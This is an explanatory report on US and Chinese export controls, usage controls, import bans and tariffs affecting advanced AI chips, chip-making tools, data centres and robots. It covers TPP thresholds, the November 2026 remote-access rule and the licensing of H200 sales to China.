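# Overlapping supply-chain controls on chips, data centres and robotics

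## What is being controlled, and by which kinds of rule

Supply-chain controls are rules by which a government limits who may buy, ship, import or use certain goods, usually on national security grounds. For decades they mainly covered weapons and "dual-use" goods, which are civilian products with military applications. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and such rules have since spread well beyond chips. The US government now also restricts foreign data centres that rent out computing power, and it keeps new models of foreign-made humanoid robots and some power equipment off the US market. China requires licences to export several minerals and magnets used in these products.

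The rules come from different laws, but they land on industries that buy from one another.

### How the three sectors depend on one another

An advanced chip begins as a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon on which machines build up circuits layer by layer. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, make about half of the world's wafers for advanced electronics, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity* (2026). Printing the finest circuit patterns requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. In *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*, Martindale (2026) treats ASML as one of the main bottlenecks in chip production.

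Chip factories also depend on robots. Robot arms load wafers into each machine, and automated vehicles carry them between machines in sealed boxes, so people rarely touch the wafers. Plant Services' *It's Just Business* reports that GlobalFoundries, a US contract chipmaker, has added four-legged inspection robots, which have completed more than 90,000 inspections at its Singapore plant, and will begin testing a humanoid in early 2027. A plant could operate without the inspection robots but not without the wafer-handling ones. That difference matters when a rule covers "robots", since the word can mean either kind.

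A data centre houses servers, the computers that hold the chips, along with their cooling and power equipment. The power equipment includes inverters, which turn the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) describes the boom in US data-centre construction as dependent on reliable sources of inverters. Data centres depend less on inverters than on chips, because a site that runs mostly on gas needs fewer inverters than one that runs on solar power and batteries.

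Robotics depends on both chips and data centres. Robots need chips for sensing and control, and compact motors, which commonly contain permanent magnets made with neodymium, a rare-earth metal. Their software needs vary more. A factory arm that repeats one weld follows a fixed program, whereas a humanoid meant for unfamiliar surroundings relies on neural networks that its developers train in data centres, on the same sort of chips used to train language models. A limit on computing power therefore strongly affects makers of humanoids but hardly affects makers of welding arms.

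Chips, data centres and robotics depend on a common set of raw materials. FP Analytics (2025) lists gallium, germanium, copper, palladium, indium, tantalum, rare earths, silicon and high-purity alumina among the materials behind recent advances in AI.

The United States imports much of what these industries use. The Commerce Department found that the country relies on imports for most types of robots and industrial machinery, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026). The National Association of Manufacturers (2025), a lobby group, told the department during the same investigation that US machinery makers could meet only 55% of current demand, and that doubling their capacity would take years and only catch up with that demand. The association was arguing against tariffs and had reason to stress the dependence, but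 the department, whose findings support restricting imports, largely agreed on the facts. They disagree about the remedy because a duty meant to revive US toolmaking also raises the cost of equipping a US plant, such as a chip factory.

### Licences, re-exports and parent companies

An export control is a rule that requires government permission, called a licence, to send certain goods, software or technology to certain places or buyers. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants these licences.

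A licence can carry conditions, as with the H200, an Nvidia processor for AI. Applications to sell it to China used to face a presumption of denial, but officials now judge them case by case (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The rule (BIS, 2026) requires the exporter to certify that supply in the United States is sufficient, that production for China will not take factory capacity away from US customers, that the buyer has adequate security procedures, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips.

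US export law can apply beyond the first sale. Suppose a US company exports a server to a distributor in Singapore. If the distributor sends the server on to Brazil, it makes a *re-export*, a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, and it may need a US licence although neither party is American. If the Brazilian buyer then hands the server to another company in Brazil, that is an in-country transfer, and a licence requirement can apply again. The last two steps fall under *extraterritorial rules*, by which one state governs transactions between parties in other countries.

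An *ultimate parent company* is the company at the top of a chain of ownership. US chip controls apply to any company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Such a company can be called a "restricted-country company" for short. The embargoed countries, which include China, make up Country Group D:5 in the regulations. A data-centre operator in Malaysia is therefore a restricted-country company if it belongs to a Singapore holding company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing.

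For about a year after the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 framework that had imposed chip licensing worldwide, there was some doubt whether the test still applied outside China. According to Quartz (2026), the practical question was whether Chinese AI companies operating in countries like Malaysia had been able to buy high-end processors. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that the requirement, which dates from November 2023, had never lapsed. In *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), Crowell & Moring interprets the requirement as covering subsidiaries wherever they are.

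### Which way the goods move, and when the rule applies

Most of the rules can be sorted by whether they govern goods leaving a country or entering it, and by whether they apply before a sale, at the border, or while the buyer is using the product.

| Kind of rule | Plain example | Direction | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item control | Nvidia needs a US licence to ship an H200 processor to China | Leaving | Before shipment |
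| Usage control | A data centre in a third country needs a US licence to supply a large amount of computing power from advanced US chips to a Chinese-owned company | Leaving, or already abroad | Before shipment and during later use |
| Import ban | A new model of foreign-made humanoid robot cannot go on sale in the United States without a special exemption | Entering | Before import or sale |
| Tariff | An importer pays a 15% duty on certain factory machinery made with steel, aluminium or copper | Entering | At the border |

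An item control depends on what the product is, usually on whether its performance exceeds a set threshold. A usage control, which US law calls an end-use control, depends on what the equipment is for or whom it serves. The leading example of a usage control is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), or the remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026. Remote access means using the computing power of chips in someone else's data centre without possessing the chips. The rule refers to "super intelligence" semiconductors because a recent executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with that term.

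Under the remote-access rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing power to restricted-country companies. If a data centre takes on such customers only later, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point. Chips already installed abroad can therefore come under a new requirement because their use has changed, although no hardware moves, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule departs from BIS's earlier advice, described in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

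The line between item and usage controls is less clear in practice than in the table, because a control on a product can include conditions on its use. The H200 needs a licence because of what it is, but BIS also asks the applicant to list remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parents are headquartered there. The buyer must screen its customers too.

The import ban on robots and inverters works through product approval. Most electronic devices need an authorization from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of communications equipment, before anyone may import, market or sell them. Equipment on the FCC's Covered List cannot receive this authorization. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) extended the list to foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" (defined as mobile robots such as humanoids and quadrupeds) and connected power inverters.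 Models it had previously authorized may stay on sale, and devices people already own are unaffected.

The robot ban depends on where a device is made. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) covers all foreign-produced devices, whatever the nationality of the maker, although the Straits Times article describes the ban as one on Chinese robots. A US company that builds its humanoids abroad therefore falls under it. Older entries on the same list name companies, such as the Chinese telecoms manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. The chip rules depend on ownership, so a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China counts as Chinese.

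A tariff leaves the product on the market and raises its price. The 15% in the table is a temporarily reduced duty on fixed industrial machinery and power equipment containing aluminum, steel or copper. An April 2026 proclamation set it, according to the White House's *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper*. Its legal basis is Section 232, which lets the president restrict imports found to threaten national security. On 28 October 2026 President Trump made such a finding for robots and industrial machinery generally. He ordered negotiations and imposed no duty, but one could still follow.

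The same product can be subject to both export and import rules. Chips need export licences, and the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a Section 232 proclamation, addresses chip imports.

### Who makes the rules

In the United States:

- BIS writes the export controls, grants the licences and enforces both.
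- The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the remote-access rule, according to the press release from BIS (2026).
- The FCC keeps the Covered List, but can add to it only at the direction of national security authorities.
- The Department of War, the former Department of Defense, can exempt listed robots and inverters by a "conditional approval"; the Department of Homeland Security can do so for inverters only.
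- The president decides on Section 232 tariffs after a Commerce Department investigation, and the US Trade Representative shares the negotiations with Commerce.

In China:

- The Ministry of Commerce runs export controls, including those on minerals and magnets.
- The General Administration of Customs enforces them at the border.
- The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, has intervened over foreign chips, and in July 2025 summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks.
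- The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning body, oversees large investment projects.

### What "package" means

These controls are separate measures that are in force together and affect the same companies. Commentary often calls them a "package", which is accurate only in that loose sense. The export controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Covered List on the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, and the tariffs on the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. Each has its own legal test, and meeting one does not establish compliance with the others. Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) tells clients to treat the robot ban and the robotics proclamation as "two separate regimes", even though they came out within three months of each other and cover some of the same machines.

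Officials do use the word "package", but for narrower things. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced a "package of rules", all of them about chips. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed "full-stack AI export packages", which are bundles of US products for sale to friendly countries rather than restrictions.

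Neither government appears to have presented its controls on the three sectors as one programme. Lawyers have done most of the grouping. The Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026), for instance, discusses the October proclamation alongside the Covered List, tariff relief for certain industrial robots, federal loan schemes and a bill for a National Robotics Commission. The AI Action Plan comes closer, since it covers chip export controls, data-centre construction and robot manufacturing in one document, but it only makes recommendations, and they do not include a ban on foreign robots.

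Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI, is the closest thing to a single programme. It began in December 2025 with seven signatories and, by the count in ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), had 25 by August 2026. At an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank, Jacob Helberg, who runs the initiative at the State Department, described the supply chain as a stack of layers: energy, minerals, components, machinery, manufacturing, data centres, models and apps. These layers cover all three sectors. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) also credits the initiative with putting every layer under a "single umbrella".

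Pax Silica covers investment and cooperation but not restrictions. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* explains that it is a declaration that does not appear to bind its signatories as a treaty would, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed in March 2026 that it had no licensing requirements attached. The Atlantic Council distinguishes a "protect" track, which includes export controls, from a "promote" track of alliances and investment. Pax Silica belongs mainly to the promote track.

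China's closest equivalent is the Export Control Law of 2020 together with the 2024 regulations on dual-use goods. These put mineral and magnet licensing under common rules, but they govern what leaves China. Other agencies have separately pressured Chinese firms over which foreign chips to buy.

The US remote-access rule contains one explicit link between the kinds of control. BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion of its chip rules may face import restrictions, so a country that fails to police the chips coming in could lose access to the US market for its own exports.

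## Export controls on chips and chip-making tools

Whether a shipment of chips needs a US licence depends on what the chip can do, where it is going and who ultimately owns the buyer. If it needs one, officials judge the application under a licence policy that may leave the outcome open or make approval very unlikely.

### How an exporter works out whether a chip needs a licence

Exporters begin with the Commerce Control List, the BIS catalogue that gives each kind of controlled product a code. Advanced chips have the code 3A090. Computers that contain them have codes of their own, so building a chip into a server does not free it from the rules. The chip entry takes in graphics processors, the specialised processors that companies design for AI, and a good many other types. What matters is speed, which BIS measures as total processing performance, or TPP. The formula appears in BIS's *Implementation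 of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third) that the chip can perform each second, in trillions. Neural networks consist mostly of such operations. The formula includes the 2 because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the chip's headline speed. Bit length is the size of the numbers. Including it puts a chip that is fast on short numbers on the same scale as one that is slower on long numbers. For example, headline speeds of 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800, the main threshold.

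Nvidia advertises the H200 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros. BIS counts only dense calculation, which doesn't use the shortcut, and the H200's dense rate is about half as high, at 990 trillion. Its TPP is therefore 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800, more than three times the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) is consistent with this, equating 12 million TPP with about 750 H200s.

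A limit on TPP alone would be easy to get round, because a company could sell several smaller chips in place of one large one. BIS therefore also calculates performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. (Only dies with non-planar transistors count, the raised kind that chipmakers use at about 16 nanometres and below.) The H200's die measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. The two numbers together put a data-centre chip in one of two classes:

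| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 up to 4,800 | 1.6 up to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 up to 5.92 |

Both classes exclude chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, if their TPP is below 4,800. Those with a TPP of 4,800 or more stay on the list, but exporters can ship some of them under a licence exception, a standing permission that replaces an individual licence.

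The licence requirement also depends on the destination. Chips in either class need a licence for China and the other arms-embargoed countries, for Macau, and for countries in two further groups that raise national security or missile concerns. Since November 2026 they have also needed one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Recipients in those five countries are exempt if they have a US parent and the supplier sends BIS a monthly report of the buyers, quantities and TPP. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only pre-approved companies.

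The ultimate-parent test applies wherever the chips are going, and BIS reads it broadly. According to Holland & Knight, the agency treats a sale as "for" a restricted-country company if that company is the direct or indirect purchaser, even when someone else receives the goods. BIS has urged companies that broke the rule because they read it more narrowly to report themselves.

Licence applications for restricted-country companies usually face a presumption of denial. For the five newly added countries, officials decide case by case, weighing the country's own export controls and how well it cooperates with BIS. For example, a Polish university can buy a server full of H200s without a licence, at least if it does not rent the computing power to Chinese companies. A Thai bank needs a licence and may get one. The Polish subsidiary of a Chinese company also needs a licence but will probably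 be refused.

### How US law reaches goods made abroad

The H200 is an American product that TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, manufactures in Taiwan (Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). Two rules extend US law beyond goods leaving US ports. Without them, Nvidia could ship the chips to China straight from Taiwan.

The *foreign direct product rule* covers a foreign-made item if specified US technology or software directly produced it, or if it was made in a plant whose major equipment derives from such technology. Suppose a Singaporean start-up designs an AI processor with a TPP of 6,000 and asks a Taiwanese foundry to make it and send it to a customer in Shenzhen. The foundry needs a US licence even though no American company takes part, because its machines depend on US technology. The rule covers so much because exceeding the thresholds is, in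 BIS's words, "extremely challenging without the use of U.S. technology, software, and tools".

Under the *de minimis rule*, a foreign product containing US-made parts falls under US law only if controlled US content exceeds a set share of its value, 25% for most destinations and 10% for a handful of embargoed ones. If a South Korean company sells China a $1 million inspection machine with $150,000 of controlled US parts, the share is 15% and the rule does not bring the machine under US law. With $300,000 of such parts, the share is 30% and the machine is covered. BIS has abolished this allowance for the items it considers most important, including some lithography machines. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new example, in which a re-exporter cannot rely on the allowance if it knows that a covered chip will end up in a restricted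 data-centre use.

The two rules are easy to confuse in the case of a server. A chip that the direct product rule covers stays covered inside a foreign-made board or server, according to The National Law Review. If a Taiwanese manufacturer's $400,000 server contains Taiwanese-made H200s, those chips therefore remain covered even if the server's share of American parts is below the 25% line.

### Controls on making chips

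A chip provides a fixed amount of computing power, while a chip-making machine can produce chips for years. The controls on tools and certain memory therefore serve a different purpose from the TPP thresholds. The US government has relaxed its policy on selling some finished chips while keeping the controls on tools.

Chip-making machines have no single score like TPP. BIS describes each kind separately, sometimes down to the metal it deposits and the temperature at which it does so. For lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, BIS calculates the smallest feature a machine can print by multiplying the wavelength of its light by 0.25 and dividing by the numerical aperture of its lens, a measure of how much light the lens gathers. Extreme ultraviolet machines are on the list whatever the result, because their wavelength is below 193 nanometres. Older immersion machines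 use light of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of about 1.35, which gives a result of about 36 nanometres. This is below the limit of 45 nanometres, so they meet that part of the test.

The controls distinguish immersion machines by *overlay*, the accuracy with which a machine lines up a new pattern on one it printed earlier. Machines with an error of 1.5 nanometres or less are on the main list (3B001), and those with an error between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres are in a second entry (3B993). Overlay matters because a factory without extreme ultraviolet machines can still print very fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times, and small misalignments ruin the result. BIS also lists upgrades that make an older machine more precise or raise its output by more than 1%, which stops a buyer from importing a permitted machine and improving it later.

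US rules also cover people. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) requires a licence for "U.S. persons" who support the development or production of certain chips in China. An American engineer may need a licence to help run an advanced Chinese factory even if none of the equipment is American.

The December 2024 rules widened these controls. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reported eight new and eight revised entries on the control list. The rule itself, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), created two more foreign direct product rules to cover foreign-made tools. One depends on the country receiving the tool. The other applies to 16 companies that BIS marked on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations to which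 exports need a licence. Countries with equivalent controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands, have exemptions.

The same rule package also placed controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. The new entry, which Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security BIS Issues Concurrent Rules* identifies as 3A090.c, covers memory whose bandwidth divided by area exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of 100 square millimetres that moves 400 gigabytes a second scores 4, so it needs a licence. The entry excludes memory that already shares a chip package with a processor, provided that processing is the package's main function. The HBM inside an H200 therefore counts as part of the H200. In practice, the control affects companies that buy memory separately to put beside their own processors, so it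 belongs with the tool controls.

These limits are hard to set. In 2022 BIS restricted the making of DRAM, ordinary working memory, at "18 nm half pitch or below". In December 2024 it replaced that phrase with two measurements from an industry roadmap: cells smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres and a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. Within weeks it found that the roadmap described a theoretical model and that factories selling "18 nm" memory used larger cells. The January 2025 rule raised the cell limit to 0.0026 square micrometres and lowered the density limit to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, which brought in plants that the earlier limits had not covered.

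### From October 2022 to November 2026

The first chip thresholds, set on 7 October 2022, applied to China and covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the processing power but had slower connections. BIS concluded that chips the thresholds did not cover were nearly as capable for training AI models.

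A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the chip test with the simpler TPP and density classes and dropped the connection-speed criterion. The rule also extended licensing well beyond China, added the parent-company test, and put 13 Chinese chip developers and related companies on the Entity List. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), issued the same day, revised the tool controls. Measures on tools and memory followed in December 2024.

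The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was far more ambitious. It required licences worldwide to regulate what BIS called the global diffusion of the most advanced AI models and of large clusters of chips. The United States and 18 close allies formed a top tier with few restrictions. China and the other arms-embargoed countries formed the bottom tier, where licences were normally refused. The remaining countries, most of the world, each faced a cap of about 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, equivalent to some 50,000 H100s (the H200's predecessor, with the same TPP). Companies that passed a security review could build beyond the cap, and small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer, needed no licence. The rule also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed models.

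The AI Diffusion Rule formally took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Kharon, a compliance-data firm, reported that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the rule 48 hours before that deadline. BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation.

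BIS announced the repeal of the Diffusion Rule before it had a replacement ready. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) compares this to throwing out a working toaster before buying another. The rule stayed on the books, unenforced, for eighteen months, until the remote-access rule removed it on 19 November 2026, along with its tiers, caps, control on model weights and exception for small orders. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and a licence exception for companies that develop and manufacture them. The Polish university in the earlier example would have come under a national cap in the Diffusion Rule, and now faces no cap.

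### What foundries and packagers must check

Thresholds work only if somebody knows the chip's true performance. A foundry makes chips that other companies design, and its contracts may forbid it to study those designs. A dishonest customer can understate a chip's performance, or order a modest-looking die and have another company package several together. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but it found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the thresholds too.

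The January 2025 rule therefore reversed the burden. If a foundry makes a logic chip (a processor rather than memory) at the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer, it must presume that the chip belongs in class 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. The same applies to the companies that package and test chips. As first written, the rule gave three ways to rebut the presumption:

- The designer is "approved" or "authorized".
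- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without HBM the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list gives the same attestation.

A foundry may estimate the number of transistors roughly, without opening the design file, by multiplying the die's area by the most transistors its process can fit in a square millimetre. For example, a 200-square-millimetre die at 100 million transistors per square millimetre would have at most 20 billion, well below the limit.

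An *approved* designer is one that US agencies have vetted and listed by name. The first list had 33 companies, among them Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Taiwan's MediaTek and the Dutch company NXP. An *authorized* designer has not been vetted this way but qualifies by being based in Taiwan or in one of the countries, mostly US allies, in Country Groups A:1 and A:5. It must not have a parent company from a restricted country, and it must give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry passes to BIS every quarter. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cutoff for this status from April to 31 December 2026. After that date, a company will keep the status only if it has applied to become approved, and then for only 180 days.

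The November 2026 rule tightened this in two ways. Designers can no longer use the transistor attestations if they or their parent companies are in China, another country where exports already needed a licence, or one of the five newly added countries. A chip in class 3A090.a now needs a licence for every destination if its designer is neither approved nor authorized.

The second change affects Israel, for example, which is a US partner with a large chip-design industry but is in neither A:1 nor A:5. An independent Israeli company therefore cannot be authorized. Unless BIS has already approved the company, its foundry needs a licence even to send an advanced chip back to Israel. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption. Nvidia's engineers in Israel should be unaffected, since they work for an approved company.

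Companies with a Chinese parent cannot join the approved list, so even their ordinary phone processors may now need a licence if they use a process introduced about ten years ago. In *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, Morales (2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had paused some deliveries while it carried out checks, and that chips for phones, televisions and cars could be affected. According to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), the pause also affected designers outside China, and TSMC has not confirmed it. If the report is right, a control that BIS based on performance now depends, for these companies, on who designed the chip.

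### Selling the H200 to China

The case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026 covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, if they were already on sale in the United States. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, falls just under the limits. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, is well over them, and the US government never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell it in China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026).

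Besides the certifications on supply and security, an applicant must show that the total processing performance (TPP) of the product it sends to China and Macau will not exceed half the total TPP of that product it has shipped to US customers. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau combined. Military users still may not buy the chips or use them remotely. A buyer that rents out the chips must not give the weights of models trained on them to anyone not named in the application.

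The relaxation applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Re-exports from third countries still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, therefore has a better chance of a licence for H200s in Beijing than in Kuala Lumpur. To qualify, chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States, where an independent laboratory tests samples and the importer pays a 25% tariff.

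Sales under the policy have been slow and have now stopped. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals, which suggests he was not the obstacle. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, says each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

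Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them but did not explain why. US policy has not changed, and ten Chinese companies have US approval to buy, but a US licence is now not enough to complete a sale. The Chinese government has been holding back imports, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

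### A chip just below the threshold, bought in large numbers

After the October 2023 rule, Nvidia built another chip for China, the H20. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Its die is as big as the H200's, so its density is 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold. The H20 falls outside every row of the table above, and the text of the control list alone did not limit how many Nvidia could send to China.

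Seven H20s have slightly more TPP than one H200, and 100,000 have about as much as 15,000 H200s. But the buyer of H20s needs more servers and electricity, and training a large model takes longer because the chips must constantly exchange results, so spreading the work over more of them wastes time. The disadvantage is smaller when a company runs a finished model, because the limit there is often how fast a chip can read its memory, and the H20's memory is nearly as fast as the H200's. TPP does not measure memory speed, but the January 2026 policy has a separate limit on memory bandwidth.

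A per-chip threshold makes computing power more expensive but doesn't limit how much buyers can get. The US government treated the H20 as an exception. In April 2025 it told Nvidia directly that the chip would need a licence, and in July it said it would grant licences. Lowering the threshold for everyone would cover more chips with ordinary uses, and a best-selling chip would still fall just below it.

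Limiting the amount requires counting chips together, which a usage control does. BIS has had one for supercomputers since 2022. It applies to Chinese systems with at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations a second) at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. The cap on H200 sales also counts chips together, but only because those chips already need a licence. The remote-access rule has the same limitation. Its threshold of 12 million TPP counts only chips on the control list, so a data centre full of chips that fall just short of the list's criteria would never reach it.

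## Controls on who may use a data centre's computing power

A Chinese company that cannot buy H200s can rent time on them in a Malaysian data centre. Until November 2026, many companies assumed that US export law did not restrict such rentals.

### Why the status of renting was unclear

The doubt goes back to January 2009, when BIS first advised that its regulations did not cover the supply of computing capacity, a position it reaffirmed in 2014 (The Legal 500, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Since October 2022, however, the United States has restricted chips because of the computing power they supply, and a tenant gets that power just as an owner does.

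The October 2023 rule that introduced the parent-company test required a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" from a restricted country. According to an article in the National Law Review (2026), the rule did not state whether "for" included chips that a Malaysian company bought to rent to a Chinese one. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand meanwhile became some of the largest importers of advanced US chips. The article attributes this to data centres built to serve Chinese tenants, though it assumes that smugglers also took some of the chips to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access a "path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the hardware.

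### The threshold of 12 million TPP

The remote-access rule requires a licence when a foreign data centre gives, or will give, companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". It covers chips, servers, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold on its own. No licence exceptions are available, and officials decide applications case by case.

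Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in question. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is just under 758, so the 758th chip takes a data centre over the limit. The National Law Review article gives equivalents for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 (95 servers of eight chips) |
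| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

WilmerHale considers the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders was more than twice as high, at 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer. But that exception counted deliveries and reset each January, so a buyer could have built up 53.8 million TPP over two years. The new threshold instead counts the computing power that restricted-country tenants can use, and it never resets.

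BIS had also told exporters in May 2025 to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. At roughly 10 kilowatts a server, the 95 servers in the table would draw about one megawatt.

A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of the leading AI companies, but it could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about five months. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that training V3 in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. The threshold therefore slows a Chinese developer training a model of that class on one provider's chips, but does not prevent it.

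The sum does not depend on how long a tenant rents the chips. A tenant who rents 800 H100s for a weekend seems to exceed the threshold, while one who rents 700 all year does not, although the year-round tenant gets about 160 times as much computing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) also points out that the rule does not clearly settle whether a provider should count separate restricted customers together. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from one provider. Each has access to 4.7 million TPP, but together they have 14.2 million, so a cautious provider would apply for a licence.

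### Linked sites and customers behind customers

A provider cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a tenant's computing between sites that operate as one. BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. A digital connection is enough to link them. For example, 400 H100s in Oslo and 400 in Stockholm count as 12.7 million TPP if a provider runs them as one pool, but as 6.3 million at each site if it runs them separately. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves restricted-country customers from the rest.

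The limit applies separately to each unconnected provider a tenant rents from. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five such providers, 3,500 in total, without any provider exceeding the limit. It would struggle to train one large model on chips in five places, but it could easily run finished models on them.

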